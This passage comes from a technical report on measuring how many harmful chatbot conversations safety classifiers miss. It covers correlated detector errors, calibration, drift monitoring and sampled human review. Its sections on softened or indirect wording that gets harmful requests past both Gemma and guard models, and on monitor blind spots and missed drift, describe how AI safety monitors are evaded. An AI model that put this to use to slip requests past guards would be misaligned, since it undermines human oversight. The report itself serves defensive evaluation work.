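The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of the benign prompts instead of 1%. With a looser threshold that flagged the same 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so most of the gain came from flagging more prompts. When Karne tightened both thresholds until the pair flagged 1% of benign prompts, the pair missed 163, more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging the two detectors' scores reduced the misses to 133, but no other pair beat the best single detector when averaged. All seven detectors together missed 184.

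At these tightened thresholds, 15 of the 21 pairs had more joint misses than independent errors would produce. The excess was usually small, with a median of 10 requests and a maximum of 23. However, this comparison covers only requests that Gemma answered in a softened version. It leaves out the overlap that arises when traffic mixes blunt requests, which nearly every detector catches, with indirect ones, which many miss.

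Even within the 344 requests, the overlap can badly distort a recall estimate. At its original threshold, WildGuard caught 167 requests and Qwen3Guard caught 99. Both missed the same 166, so both must have caught the same 88. Two independent detectors with the same catch rates would have both caught about 48. An analyst who saw only the catches and applied capture-recapture would estimate 188 harmful requests, not 344.

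| | Requests caught | True recall | Capture-recapture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 167 | 49% | 89% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99 | 29% | 53% |

Both estimates are nearly twice the true recall, although two different organisations built the guards.

### Blunt wording as a shared signal of harm

Karne argues that Gemma and the detectors fail on the same requests because they all treat explicit wording as evidence of harm, so when a harmful request is softly worded, Gemma answers it and the detectors let it through.

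Karne measured how far the models' activations for each request lay along the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and called this the harm reading. For the 344 requests, Gemma's harm reading was 3.8 standard deviations lower for the version it answered than for the blunt version, and Qwen3Guard's was 2.1 lower.

Karne also ran a steering test, which changes a model's activations to see how its output responds. Karne took the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for blunt and indirect requests as an "explicitness direction". Karne then added this direction to the activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered, without changing their text. A full step along the direction is the average distance between the indirect and blunt versions.

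| Change to the activations | Flag rate, half step | Flag rate, full step |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 28% | 26% |
| Explicitness direction | 91% | 100% |
| Explicitness direction with its harm component removed | 57% | 85% |
| Explicitness direction computed from harmless prompts | 70% | 96% |

Without any change, the flag rate was 26%. Karne computed the direction in the last row from harmless WildChat prompts in three wordings. It contains nothing about harmful requests, but it still made Qwen3Guard flag almost all of them. Karne regards the test as consistent with the explanation rather than proof of it. The test involved only one guard, and removing one harm direction may leave information about harm elsewhere in the activations.

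Training can also reduce the weakness. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of 450 harmful requests and tested it on other requests. Recall on answered indirect requests rose from 24% to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. When the training data also included harmless prompts in all three wordings, those false alarms fell to 1.1% and recall was 89%.

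Other training data can create a blind spot. When Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a common remedy for false alarms, the guard lost all the recall it had gained on 24 other benchmarks. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a similar problem with a guard for chatbot responses. Relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe halved the false-positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. If two companies used the same remedy, their detectors could miss the same conversations.

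### Shared errors among language models

A company that uses a language model to check its classifier also needs to know how often language models make the same mistakes. Most measurements of this come from tasks other than safety classification.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. This is only indirect evidence about safety labels. A harmful conversation has only one wrong label, so two detectors that both get it wrong always agree, and recall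 estimates depend instead on how often they are wrong about the same conversations.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge open-ended answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this is legitimate, because models similar to a judge may also be more accurate, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). If a company builds its classifier and its judge from the same base model, the judge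 may well accept the classifier's mistakes for similar reasons.

Using more judges helps less than we might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

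effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges therefore provide about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could provide more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Even when the nine agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but people have an advantage in this test because their own majority defines the right answer.

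The newest measurements give higher correlations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On a general benchmark, the models were right 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one model erred, another made the same error 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, accuracy dropped to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

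Some of these shared errors may come from faults in the benchmarks. In a review of 3,107 apparent errors by one version of its guard, *HaloGuard 2.0* attributes 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to disagreements about policy, with some errors in both groups. When a label is wrong, every judge that correctly disagrees with it appears to make the same error. The most accurate judges make few real errors, so wrong labels could account for much of the correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected their estimate for ten weaker open-weight judges, but that result may not hold for the most accurate ones.

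Difficult items also explain some of the correlation. When Hossain and colleagues compared items of similar difficulty for the strongest models, the average correlation between pairs of those models on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.42 to 0.19. But correlation biases the overlap method's recall estimate even when shared difficulty causes it.

### What agreement with a model judge can mean

A classifier and a model judge that mostly agree, as in Anthropic's Clio comparison, may share a weakness, such as missing indirectly worded requests. The measured correlations are large enough to distort a recall estimate badly. The table shows an example in which a classifier catches 60% of harmful conversations and a judge catches 50%. It gives the recall that the overlap method would estimate for the classifier if their misses had the same correlation as the errors that Hossain and colleagues measured on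 PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Correlation between misses | Where the correlation comes from | Estimated recall (true value 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 60% |
| 0.17 | A leading model and a small open-weight model | 68% |
| 0.42 | Leading models from different companies | 81% |
| 0.60 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 89% |

These estimates only illustrate how large the error could be. Choosing between two responses is a different task from flagging a conversation, and a small classifier may not share a large judge's mistakes to the same degree.

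### Judges that might err differently

A judge can read the reply as well as the request, whereas the guards in Karne's experiment read only the request. The two graders that read Gemma's replies to the 344 softened requests both found harm in 297 cases, while the best guard caught 191. This is good evidence that replies contain information the requests lack. But the graders compared each reply with the original request, which was usually more explicit than the version Gemma answered. A judge reading a live conversation would see only the softened request, not the original, so it might do less well.

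Earlier messages can help for a similar reason. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) groups the gaming platform's messages into 50-line conversations before a language model labels them, because a message that looks innocent alone may be part of grooming. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) also finds that context is important for recognising harassment, although its system performed only modestly on the harassing conversations.

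More text can also make harm harder to detect. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varied the harmful share of a long prompt from 5% to 50%. Models did best when about a quarter of the prompt was harmful and worse when the share was very low or very high. A judge that reads a whole conversation could therefore overlook a single harmful message that a message-by-message classifier would catch. The two would make different mistakes, which is useful for estimating recall even if the judge is no better overall.

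The idea that a new policy prompt makes a judge's errors independent has less support. Karne ran gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict, with two different policies. The model missed 153 of the 344 requests with one policy and 172 with the other, and with both it caught refused requests more often than answered ones. The difference between the policies may be partly noise, since 17–25% of the model's verdicts changed from one run to the next.

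The most hopeful result for stacking is that six of the 21 pairs had no more joint misses than independence predicts. Four of those six included gpt-oss-safeguard, whose reasoning may lead it to miss different conversations than the other detectors do. But its scores were so close to the maximum that tiny numerical variations decided some verdicts, and random verdicts also make errors look independent.

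Changing the form of the prompt made little difference in the other studies. Rewording the question left Kohli's nine judges with about 2.2 effective votes, and asking them to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.9. Hossain and colleagues found that, on their general benchmark, judges' errors were as closely correlated when their prompts differed in style as when they shared one. Neither study tested a prompt that gave the judge a different definition of harm.

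Choosing a different kind of model looks more promising. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the error correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was 0.17, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. The small models were nearly as accurate on that dataset (65% against 68%), so a much higher error rate doesn't explain the lower correlation.

A company can also train a second model to predict when its classifier is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests such models on datasets they had not seen in training. Using one type to identify errors raised accuracy over always trusting the classifier by 14.4 percentage points for Granite Guardian, but by only 1.2 points for the more accurate GPT-OSS. The second model learns from labelled errors, so the company first has to find and label some of its classifier's misses.

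## Estimating recall from the classifier's own scores

A second detector helps to estimate recall only if it makes different mistakes from the classifier. A company can instead try to use the classifier's scores alone. If each score is the true probability that a conversation is harmful, the company can estimate the number of misses by adding up the scores of the unflagged conversations, without having anyone read them.

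### The expected number of misses

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often harm occurs. For example, 20% of the conversations with a score of 0.2 should be harmful, so ten unflagged conversations with that score would contain two misses on average. Over all traffic,

expected misses = sum of the scores of the unflagged conversations, and

expected correct flags = sum of the scores of the flagged conversations.

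*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses these formulas to predict how well a classifier sorts astronomical objects when their true classes are unknown. NannyML, an open-source library, does the same calculation for any two-class classifier.

In the million-conversation example, the 3,000 flagged conversations would have a mean score of 0.4, which gives 1,200 correct flags. The 997,000 unflagged ones would have a mean score of 0.0008, which gives about 800 misses and a recall of 60%. But if 0.8% of the unflagged conversations were actually harmful, rather than 0.08%, recall would be only 13%. In both cases, a typical unflagged conversation would almost certainly be harmless, as its low score implies.

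#### Why the lowest scores matter so much

Suppose the unflagged conversations fall into three groups.

| Score | Conversations | Mean score | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 0.2 | 400 |
| Low | 10,000 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Very low | 985,000 | 0.0002 | 197 |

The total is again about 800 misses. The first two groups are small enough for reviewers to check, and an error there would have a limited effect on the estimate. If the true rate of harm in the third group were one in 1,000 instead of one in 5,000, there would be nearly 1,600 misses and recall would be 43%. At one in 133, recall would be 13%.

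The company has few labels for that third group because its reviewers mostly see flagged conversations. If it labelled 1,000 conversations from the group, and one in 5,000 were harmful, it would expect to find 0.2 harmful ones. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would expect to find one. It could easily find none in either case. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012), which estimates precision and recall from many scores and a few labels, notes that a single label can have a large effect at the extremes of the score range.

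Recalibrating the scores doesn't avoid the problem. The usual methods fit a simple curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. If most of the labels come from high-scoring conversations, the curve's values for very low scores are extrapolated.

### How well calibrated guard models are

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, the probability the model assigns to its verdict. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe anything above 10% as poor in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*.

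An ECE of 1% is excellent by that standard, but it is too high for estimating recall when harm is rare. If the unflagged conversations have a mean score of 0.08% and 0.8% of them are harmful, the mean score is off by only 0.72 percentage points. A classifier with an ECE of about 0.7% could therefore have a recall of 13% when its scores imply 60%.

Actual guard models have much larger errors. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on public benchmarks and found that most were overconfident. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had the highest F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of any guard, at 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar.

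Newer guards have similar problems. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 guards on seven datasets excluded from the training of the paper's own guard. The table shows five of the guards.

| Guard | Lowest ECE on any dataset | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 1.9% | 16.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.5% | 26.6% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard | 2.1% | 23.8% | 10.9% |
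| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.2% | 26.9% | 13.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 3.3% | 65.4% | 25.8% |

LLaDA-Guard, which has the best average, is Lek and colleagues' own model. All five guards did best on the same dataset, so a company that tested only on that one would get too favorable an impression of any of them. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best average score for ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, but its calibration was worse than that of several weaker guards.

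A classifier's calibration depends on how common harm is. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the texts are harmful. A score of 0.5 is then equally common among harmful and harmless texts. In live traffic where 0.2% of conversations are harmful, a conversation with that score has only a 0.2% chance of being harmful, so adding up the raw scores would hugely overestimate the misses. The company could correct the scores if it knew how common harm is in live traffic, but then it could calculate recall from its reviewed flags without using the scores.

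Some guards also produce scores that are useless for estimating recall. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that gives only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. The label-only guard had an ECE of 4.3%, which fell to 1.5% after a simple rescaling. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of items a score of practically zero or one. If all the unflagged conversations score zero, the formula gives a recall of 100%, however many harmful conversations the guard missed.

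*UniGuard* (2026) also tests a guard on unfamiliar kinds of input, such as the work of AI agents. The guard's confidence scores were not stable across kinds of input without a training step designed to improve calibration.

### Predicting performance after traffic changes

A company may have good labels from one month and want to know how well the classifier is doing several months later. Some methods use the classifier's confidence to predict its accuracy on new, unlabelled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known one, average thresholded confidence (ATC).

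Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses labelled data to choose a confidence cutoff, set so that the share of examples below it equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier gets 10% of the labelled examples wrong, and 10% of all the labelled examples have a confidence below 0.8, the cutoff is 0.8. If 14% of the new examples then fall below 0.8, ATC predicts a 14% error rate on the new data. The classifier needn't be calibrated on the new data, but the share of examples below the cutoff must still match the error rate. In tests on image and text benchmarks, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

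Accuracy is the wrong thing to estimate for a safety classifier, though, because it barely changes with recall when harm is rare. ATC also doesn't separate misses from false alarms. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes a method that calibrates the scores separately for each predicted class, and can then estimate recall as well as accuracy. For a safety classifier, this would mean calibrating the unflagged conversations separately from the flagged ones, which requires labels for the unflagged conversations.

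#### What no method can do

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can predict accuracy after every kind of change. The scores and the old labels determine the new accuracy only if we assume something about how the traffic changed. They discuss two common assumptions. Under covariate shift, the mix of conversations changes, but any given conversation is as likely to be harmful as before. Under label shift, harm becomes more or less common, but harmful and harmless conversations each look the same as before.

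The two assumptions can give different answers from the same data. Suppose flags in the example double from 3,000 to 6,000 the next month, while total traffic stays at a million. For simplicity, the table below treats all flagged conversations alike and all unflagged ones alike. The third row uses the same probabilities of harm as covariate shift, except that 5,000 harmful conversations written in a new code have replaced harmless ones and get the same low scores.

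| What changed | Correct flags | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 2,400 | 800 | 40% | 75% |
| Label shift | 4,200 | 2,800 | 70% | 60% |
| Covariate shift plus a new code | 2,400 | 5,800 | 40% | 29% |

The company can tell the first two rows apart by reviewing the new flags, because the flags' precision differs between them. It can't tell the first row from the third, because the flags, scores and precision are the same in both. Reusing last month's calibration also assumes covariate shift, so the expected-miss formula would give the first answer in both cases.

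*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) gives upper and lower limits for recall instead of a single figure. The method combines the classifier's outputs with labels that are easy to produce but unreliable, such as those from keyword rules. It also needs an accurate estimate of prevalence, which the company lacks.

### Regime-Conditional Verification

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the chance that each of the classifier's verdicts is wrong, monitor those estimates for change, and collect new labels when they rise. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) built and tested such a system in *Regime-Conditional Verification*.

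#### What it estimates

The system uses probes, like those in Karne's experiment, to estimate the probability that a verdict conflicts with the company's written policy, based on the classifier's internal state just before it gives the verdict. It uses one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, because a safe verdict can be wrong only by missing harm and an unsafe one only by blocking something harmless. If the estimated probability is above 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

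If the probes are calibrated to current traffic, their average error estimate for safe verdicts equals the false omission rate. This is the expected-miss formula with a score that uses more information. Sandoval and Topcu prove the result and stress that it doesn't hold once drift has made the probes miscalibrated.

They tested the system with three classifiers on two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, supplied the labels by applying the policy. The system caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. The share of safe items blocked fell in three of the six tests and rose by up to 7 percentage points in the other three.

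Probes that could read only the classifier's score caught 22% of Llama Guard 3's misses on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 70% for probes that read the internal state. For WildGuard on WildGuardMix, the figures were 3% and 29%. Sandoval and Topcu explain that missed items tend to have confidently safe scores, which carry little information about the error. A calibrated score could still give the right total number of misses in traffic like the training data. But if it barely distinguishes misses from harmless items, it is unlikely to show that misses have become more common.

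The gains also depend on whose labels are treated as correct. Against the datasets' human labels, agreement improved after correction in four of the six tests, but WildGuard's agreement on WildGuardMix fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. WildGuard had trained on some of those items, which probably inflated the 98.7% figure.

#### Checking a classifier after drift

Sandoval and Topcu simulated drift by adding a new category of harm to WildGuardMix traffic that Llama Guard 3 was checking. The new category's share of the traffic rose steadily from zero to 30%. They ran the simulation ten times for each of ten categories. A monitor counted verdicts with a high estimated chance of error and raised an alarm if the count stayed above its normal level.

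The monitor detected the drift in all 100 runs, but typically only when the new material made up 11.5% of traffic, which would be 115,000 conversations in a month of a million. A real campaign could be far smaller and go unnoticed. The monitor also gave 14 false alarms in 90 runs on traffic without drift. A version of ATC adapted for the same job gave a false alarm in all 90, because the share of low-confidence items happened to be 7.3% in that traffic and 6.1% in the sample used to set the alarm.

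After an alarm, the system follows these steps:

1. The company labels 300 items from the changed traffic and uses them to update the probes.
2. It tests the updated probes on another 300 labelled items.
3. It accepts the update if recall is no more than 5 points below its level before the drift, and the share of safe items blocked is no more than 5 points above.
4. If the update fails, the company labels another 300 items and tries again, up to four attempts in all.
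5. If every attempt fails, it retrains the classifier itself.

Recall here comes from the labels in step 2, not from the probes' own estimates. There are so few labels that the recall estimate has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the 5-point tolerance. If the standard error is 6 points, an update that lowers true recall by 10 points will still pass about one time in five.

Even this precision is possible only because harm was common in the test traffic. One of the 300-item test sets contained 47 unsafe items. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample of 300 conversations would contain 0.6 harmful ones on average, and the company would have to label about 23,500 to find 47.

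#### What it did not repair

The system repaired 79 of the 100 cases of drift within its budget, 64 of them at the first attempt. A case counted as repaired if the updated probes met the standard, whether or not the update had improved them. Recall rose in 44 of the 79 cases, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, with a median gain of 1.4 points.

Sandoval and Topcu repeated the experiment without the budget limit and kept adding labels until they ran out of data. 87 cases passed and 13 never did, even with up to 3,720 labels. Disinformation, mental health, toxic language and violence had three failures each, and stereotypes had one. Across those 13 cases, the median change in recall between the first 300 labels and the last was zero, though recall was still rising in two of them when the data ran out.

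They retrained the classifier in one failed case. Its own recall rose by 6.3 points, but it usually blocked too many safe items until they refitted the probes. On a larger test set of 2,820 items, both the retrained classifier with new probes and the original classifier with updated probes met the standard, so the earlier failure came from the small test set and the retraining may have been unnecessary.

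The most worrying failures occurred when one kind of drift followed another. After each repair, the monitor used the new mixture of traffic as its baseline. In two of five such sequences, it eventually failed to raise an alarm, once for material harm and once for fraud. By then, material from earlier campaigns made up 43% of the baseline in one sequence and 54% in the other. Without an alarm there was no audit, and so no labels to show whether the classifier was missing the new harm.

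The experiments covered only simulated drift in single exchanges in English. To use the method, a company needs access to its classifier's internal state, which it usually has for its own models but not for those it uses through another company's service.

### Guaranteed false-alarm rates

Some methods offer a statistical guarantee about a classifier's errors, but it usually covers false alarms rather than misses. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study a monitor that scores a reply or conversation as it unfolds and raises an alarm the first time the estimated probability of safety falls below a threshold. They use labelled examples to set the threshold so that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit.

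One version of the method picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(false alarms + 1) / (harmless examples + 1) ≤ limit.

With 1,000 harmless examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold can flag at most nine of them. The false-alarm rate on new conversations is then at most 1% on average, as long as they come from the same kind of traffic as the examples. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen level of confidence, but usually catches fewer harmful conversations.

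The formula doesn't involve any harmful conversations, so it can't guarantee recall. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Schirmer and colleagues found that the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit on two datasets of harmful exchanges, but recall differed greatly. It was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scores came from a model trained for that dataset. On conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave, the scores came from Llama Guard and recall levelled off below 80%. In a test on mathematical errors with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong solutions when a specialised model scored each step, but only about half when it used the solving model's own confidence. Karne's seven detectors also differed widely in recall at the same 1% false-positive rate.

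The same method can limit the miss rate instead. The company applies the formula to harmful examples, counts misses in place of false alarms, and picks the least sensitive threshold that meets the limit. With 100 harmful examples and a limit of 20%, the threshold can miss at most 19 of them. Schirmer and colleagues tested this only on mathematical errors. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but low limits led to many false alarms.

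Almost all conversations are harmless, so a random sample contains plenty of harmless examples but few harmful ones. If the company took its harmful examples from past flags instead, the guarantee would cover only conversations like those the classifier already catches.

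## Measuring recall by human review of samples

The most direct way to estimate recall is to have people read a random sample of the unflagged conversations and count the misses. Unlike the methods based on scores or on a second detector, this method needs no assumption about how the classifier's errors arise. It is expensive, though, because misses are so rare that reviewers must read many conversations to find a few.

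### A recall estimate from two samples

Reviewers label one random sample of flagged conversations and another of unflagged ones. The company then scales each result up to the whole group:

estimated correct flags = number of flags × share of sampled flags that are correct,

estimated misses = number of unflagged conversations × share of those sampled that are harmful, and

estimated recall = correct flags / (correct flags + misses).

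Suppose the company in the worked example labels 500 of its 3,000 flagged conversations and finds that 200 are harmful, for an estimated total of 1,200 correct flags. It also labels 25,000 of the 997,000 unflagged conversations and finds 20 misses, for an estimated total of about 800. The estimated recall is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%.

The standard error of this estimate is approximately

recall × miss rate × √(a² + b²),

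where a and b are the relative standard errors of the two counts, correct flags and misses. When harm is rare, the relative error of the misses is about one divided by the square root of the number found. With 20 misses, b is 22%, while a is only about 5%. The standard error is therefore 5.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 49% to 71%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 20 misses. If reviewers checked all 3,000 flags instead of 500, the interval would shrink by less than half a point at each end.

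### What random sampling costs

Wei and colleagues calculate how many labels a simple random sample needs. If p is the false omission rate (their "false negative rate"), estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence takes

(1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p labels, or roughly 96 / p.

The first three rows below are their figures, rounded. The last applies the same formula to the worked example.

| Rate to estimate | Labels for ±20% | Labels for ±10% | Labels for ±5% |
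|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,460 | 13,800 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 38,000 | 152,000 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 384,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.08% | 120,000 | 480,000 | 1.9 million |

In every row, the ±20% sample contains just under 100 harmful items. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) gives the same rule of thumb for measuring violations on YouTube. If harm were equally common, a company with a billion conversations would need about as many labels as one with a million.

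With 120,000 labels, the company could estimate that the classifier misses between about 640 and 960 harmful conversations, and that its recall is between 56% and 65%. Wei and colleagues' annotator labelled about 600 Reddit comments an hour. At that speed, 120,000 labels would take 200 hours, but conversations with an assistant are usually much longer than Reddit comments.

#### When reviewers find no misses

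A sample with no misses still gives an upper bound on p, the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful. The chance of finding no harmful conversations in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 / n. The true share is therefore below about 3 / n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

| Unflagged conversations read, none harmful | False omission rate below | Misses below | Recall above |
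|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,991 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 299 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 98% |

The table assumes 1,200 correct flags, as in the example. A clean sample of 1,000 offers little reassurance, because the classifier in the example misses 800 harmful conversations and a sample of that size would still be clean 45% of the time.

The rule of three also applies when a detector catches nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated quality check on a food-ordering assistant. The check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects, so its recall was below 13% (3 / 23). That limit treats the defects as independent, although several may have had the same cause. The check caught nothing because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. A language model had noted suspected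 bugs in over half of the conversations in a larger set, but the check didn't use the model's notes or scores.

### Elusion tests in legal discovery

Lawyers have faced this problem for years, because each side in a lawsuit may have to search a huge collection of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software sets aside the documents it classifies as irrelevant, and reviewers read a random sample of them. The share that turns out to be relevant is called the elusion rate, another name for the false omission rate.

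*There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, gives an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 from a discard pile of about 100,000. The elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is then between 0.06% and 0.81%, so the pile contains about 60 to 810 relevant documents. The search had already found roughly 4,000, so recall is between 83% and 99%.

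That range may be good enough for a court, but the same result would be nearly useless to the AI company. If between 0.06% and 0.81% of the 997,000 unflagged conversations are harmful, the classifier missed about 600 to 8,100, so its recall could be anywhere from 13% to 67%. An elusion rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many items were correctly found.

Reviewers can also estimate recall by sampling the whole collection and checking what share of the relevant documents in the sample the search had found. Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, estimates that this requires reviewing about 400 divided by the prevalence, which would be 200,000 conversations in the worked example. Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately requires less review because the company doesn't have to rely on a random sample of all conversations to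 include enough correctly flagged ones.

Dimm also criticises a shortcut called accept-on-zero testing, in which a search passes only if the sample contains no missed documents. The test requires a sample of about 12 divided by the prevalence, or 6,000 conversations in the example. That sample would contain 12 harmful conversations on average, so a good classifier that catches 90% of harmful conversations would miss an average of 1.2 and fail the test 70% of the time. Dimm proposes testing in several stages, with the amount of reading depending on the true recall.

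Elusion tests can also overlook reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS explains that some discarded documents were never reviewed, while others were read by someone who judged them irrelevant. A sample of only the unreviewed documents can't reveal relevant ones that a reviewer wrongly discarded. The equivalent for an AI company is a harmful conversation that the classifier flagged but a reviewer dismissed, so the system as a whole missed it.

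### Stratified sampling

Reviewers can find more misses with the same effort if they read more of the conversations where misses are likely. In stratified sampling, the company divides the unflagged conversations into groups (strata), usually by a model's score, and draws a random sample from each. The estimate is a weighted average:

false omission rate = sum over groups of (W × p),

where W is the group's share of all unflagged conversations and p is the share of its sample that reviewers found harmful. If n is the number of labels in a group and the groups are large, the variance is

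sum over groups of W² × p(1 − p) / n.

The best allocation gives each group a number of labels proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)). Larger groups get more labels, and so do groups where harmful and harmless conversations are more evenly mixed.

With the three score groups from the earlier section, estimating the misses to within 20% would take about 39,000 labels instead of 120,000, divided as follows.

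| Score group | Conversations | Misses | Labels | Misses found on average | Misses each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 400 | 1,950 | 390 | 1 |
| Low | 10,000 | 200 | 3,400 | 68 | 3 |
| Very low | 985,000 | 197 | 34,000 | 7 | 29 |

Most of the labels go to the very-low group, yet it still accounts for 86% of the variance. Reviewers find only seven misses there on average, and each one adds 29 to the estimated total. Stratification greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but the company still has to read many conversations that look harmless.

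#### Why a poor scoring model doesn't bias the estimate

The scores only determine which group a conversation belongs to. People decide whether it is harmful, and the weights come from the known sizes of the groups. If a miss gets a very low score by mistake, it is less likely to be selected but counts for more when reviewers find it, so the estimate is still correct on average. If the scoring model were useless, every group would have about the same rate of harm, and grouping would not reduce the number of reviews needed.

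The company doesn't know each group's rate of harm in advance, so it can't calculate exactly how best to divide the labels among groups. Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample from every group and using the results to allocate the remaining labels. They add one imaginary harmful label and one imaginary harmless one to each pilot, so that a group with no misses in its pilot can still get more labels. If the pilot labels also count towards the final estimate, the estimate will be slightly too low on average, because a group whose pilot contained few misses by chance gets fewer further labels to correct the error. The company can avoid this by leaving the pilot out of the final calculation.

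#### A test on news comments

Wei and colleagues tested the method on CivilComments, 1.7 million comments from news sites already labelled by people for toxicity. They estimated the recall of the keyword filter mentioned earlier, which removed any comment containing one of ten words and caught 33% of the toxic ones. They hid the labels, revealed them one at a time to simulate human review, and counted how many they needed to estimate the share of the remaining comments that were toxic (4.1%) to within 20%. That precision puts the filter's recall between 29% and 38%.

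| Sampling method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2,247 |
| Groups from a simple word-based model | 1,242 |
| Groups from RoBERTa, a stronger language model | 940 |
| Best possible groups from RoBERTa, with their rates known in advance | 353 |

The second and third rows use eight equal-sized groups and 50 pilot labels in each. Even the weak scoring model saved 45% of the labels, and the stronger one saved 58%. The last row is a theoretical limit, since a company would need all the labels to reach it.

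These settings would need to change for rarer harm. In the worked example, 400 pilot labels spread over equal-sized groups would include only 0.3 misses on average, so the pilot would give almost no information about how to allocate the remaining labels. Equal-sized groups are also too coarse. With eight of them, the 12,000 highest-scoring conversations would share a group with more than 110,000 others, and the company would need about 67,000 labels instead of 39,000. Wei and colleagues also found that adding groups doesn't help at low prevalence, because each group then has too few pilot labels.

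#### A test on Reddit

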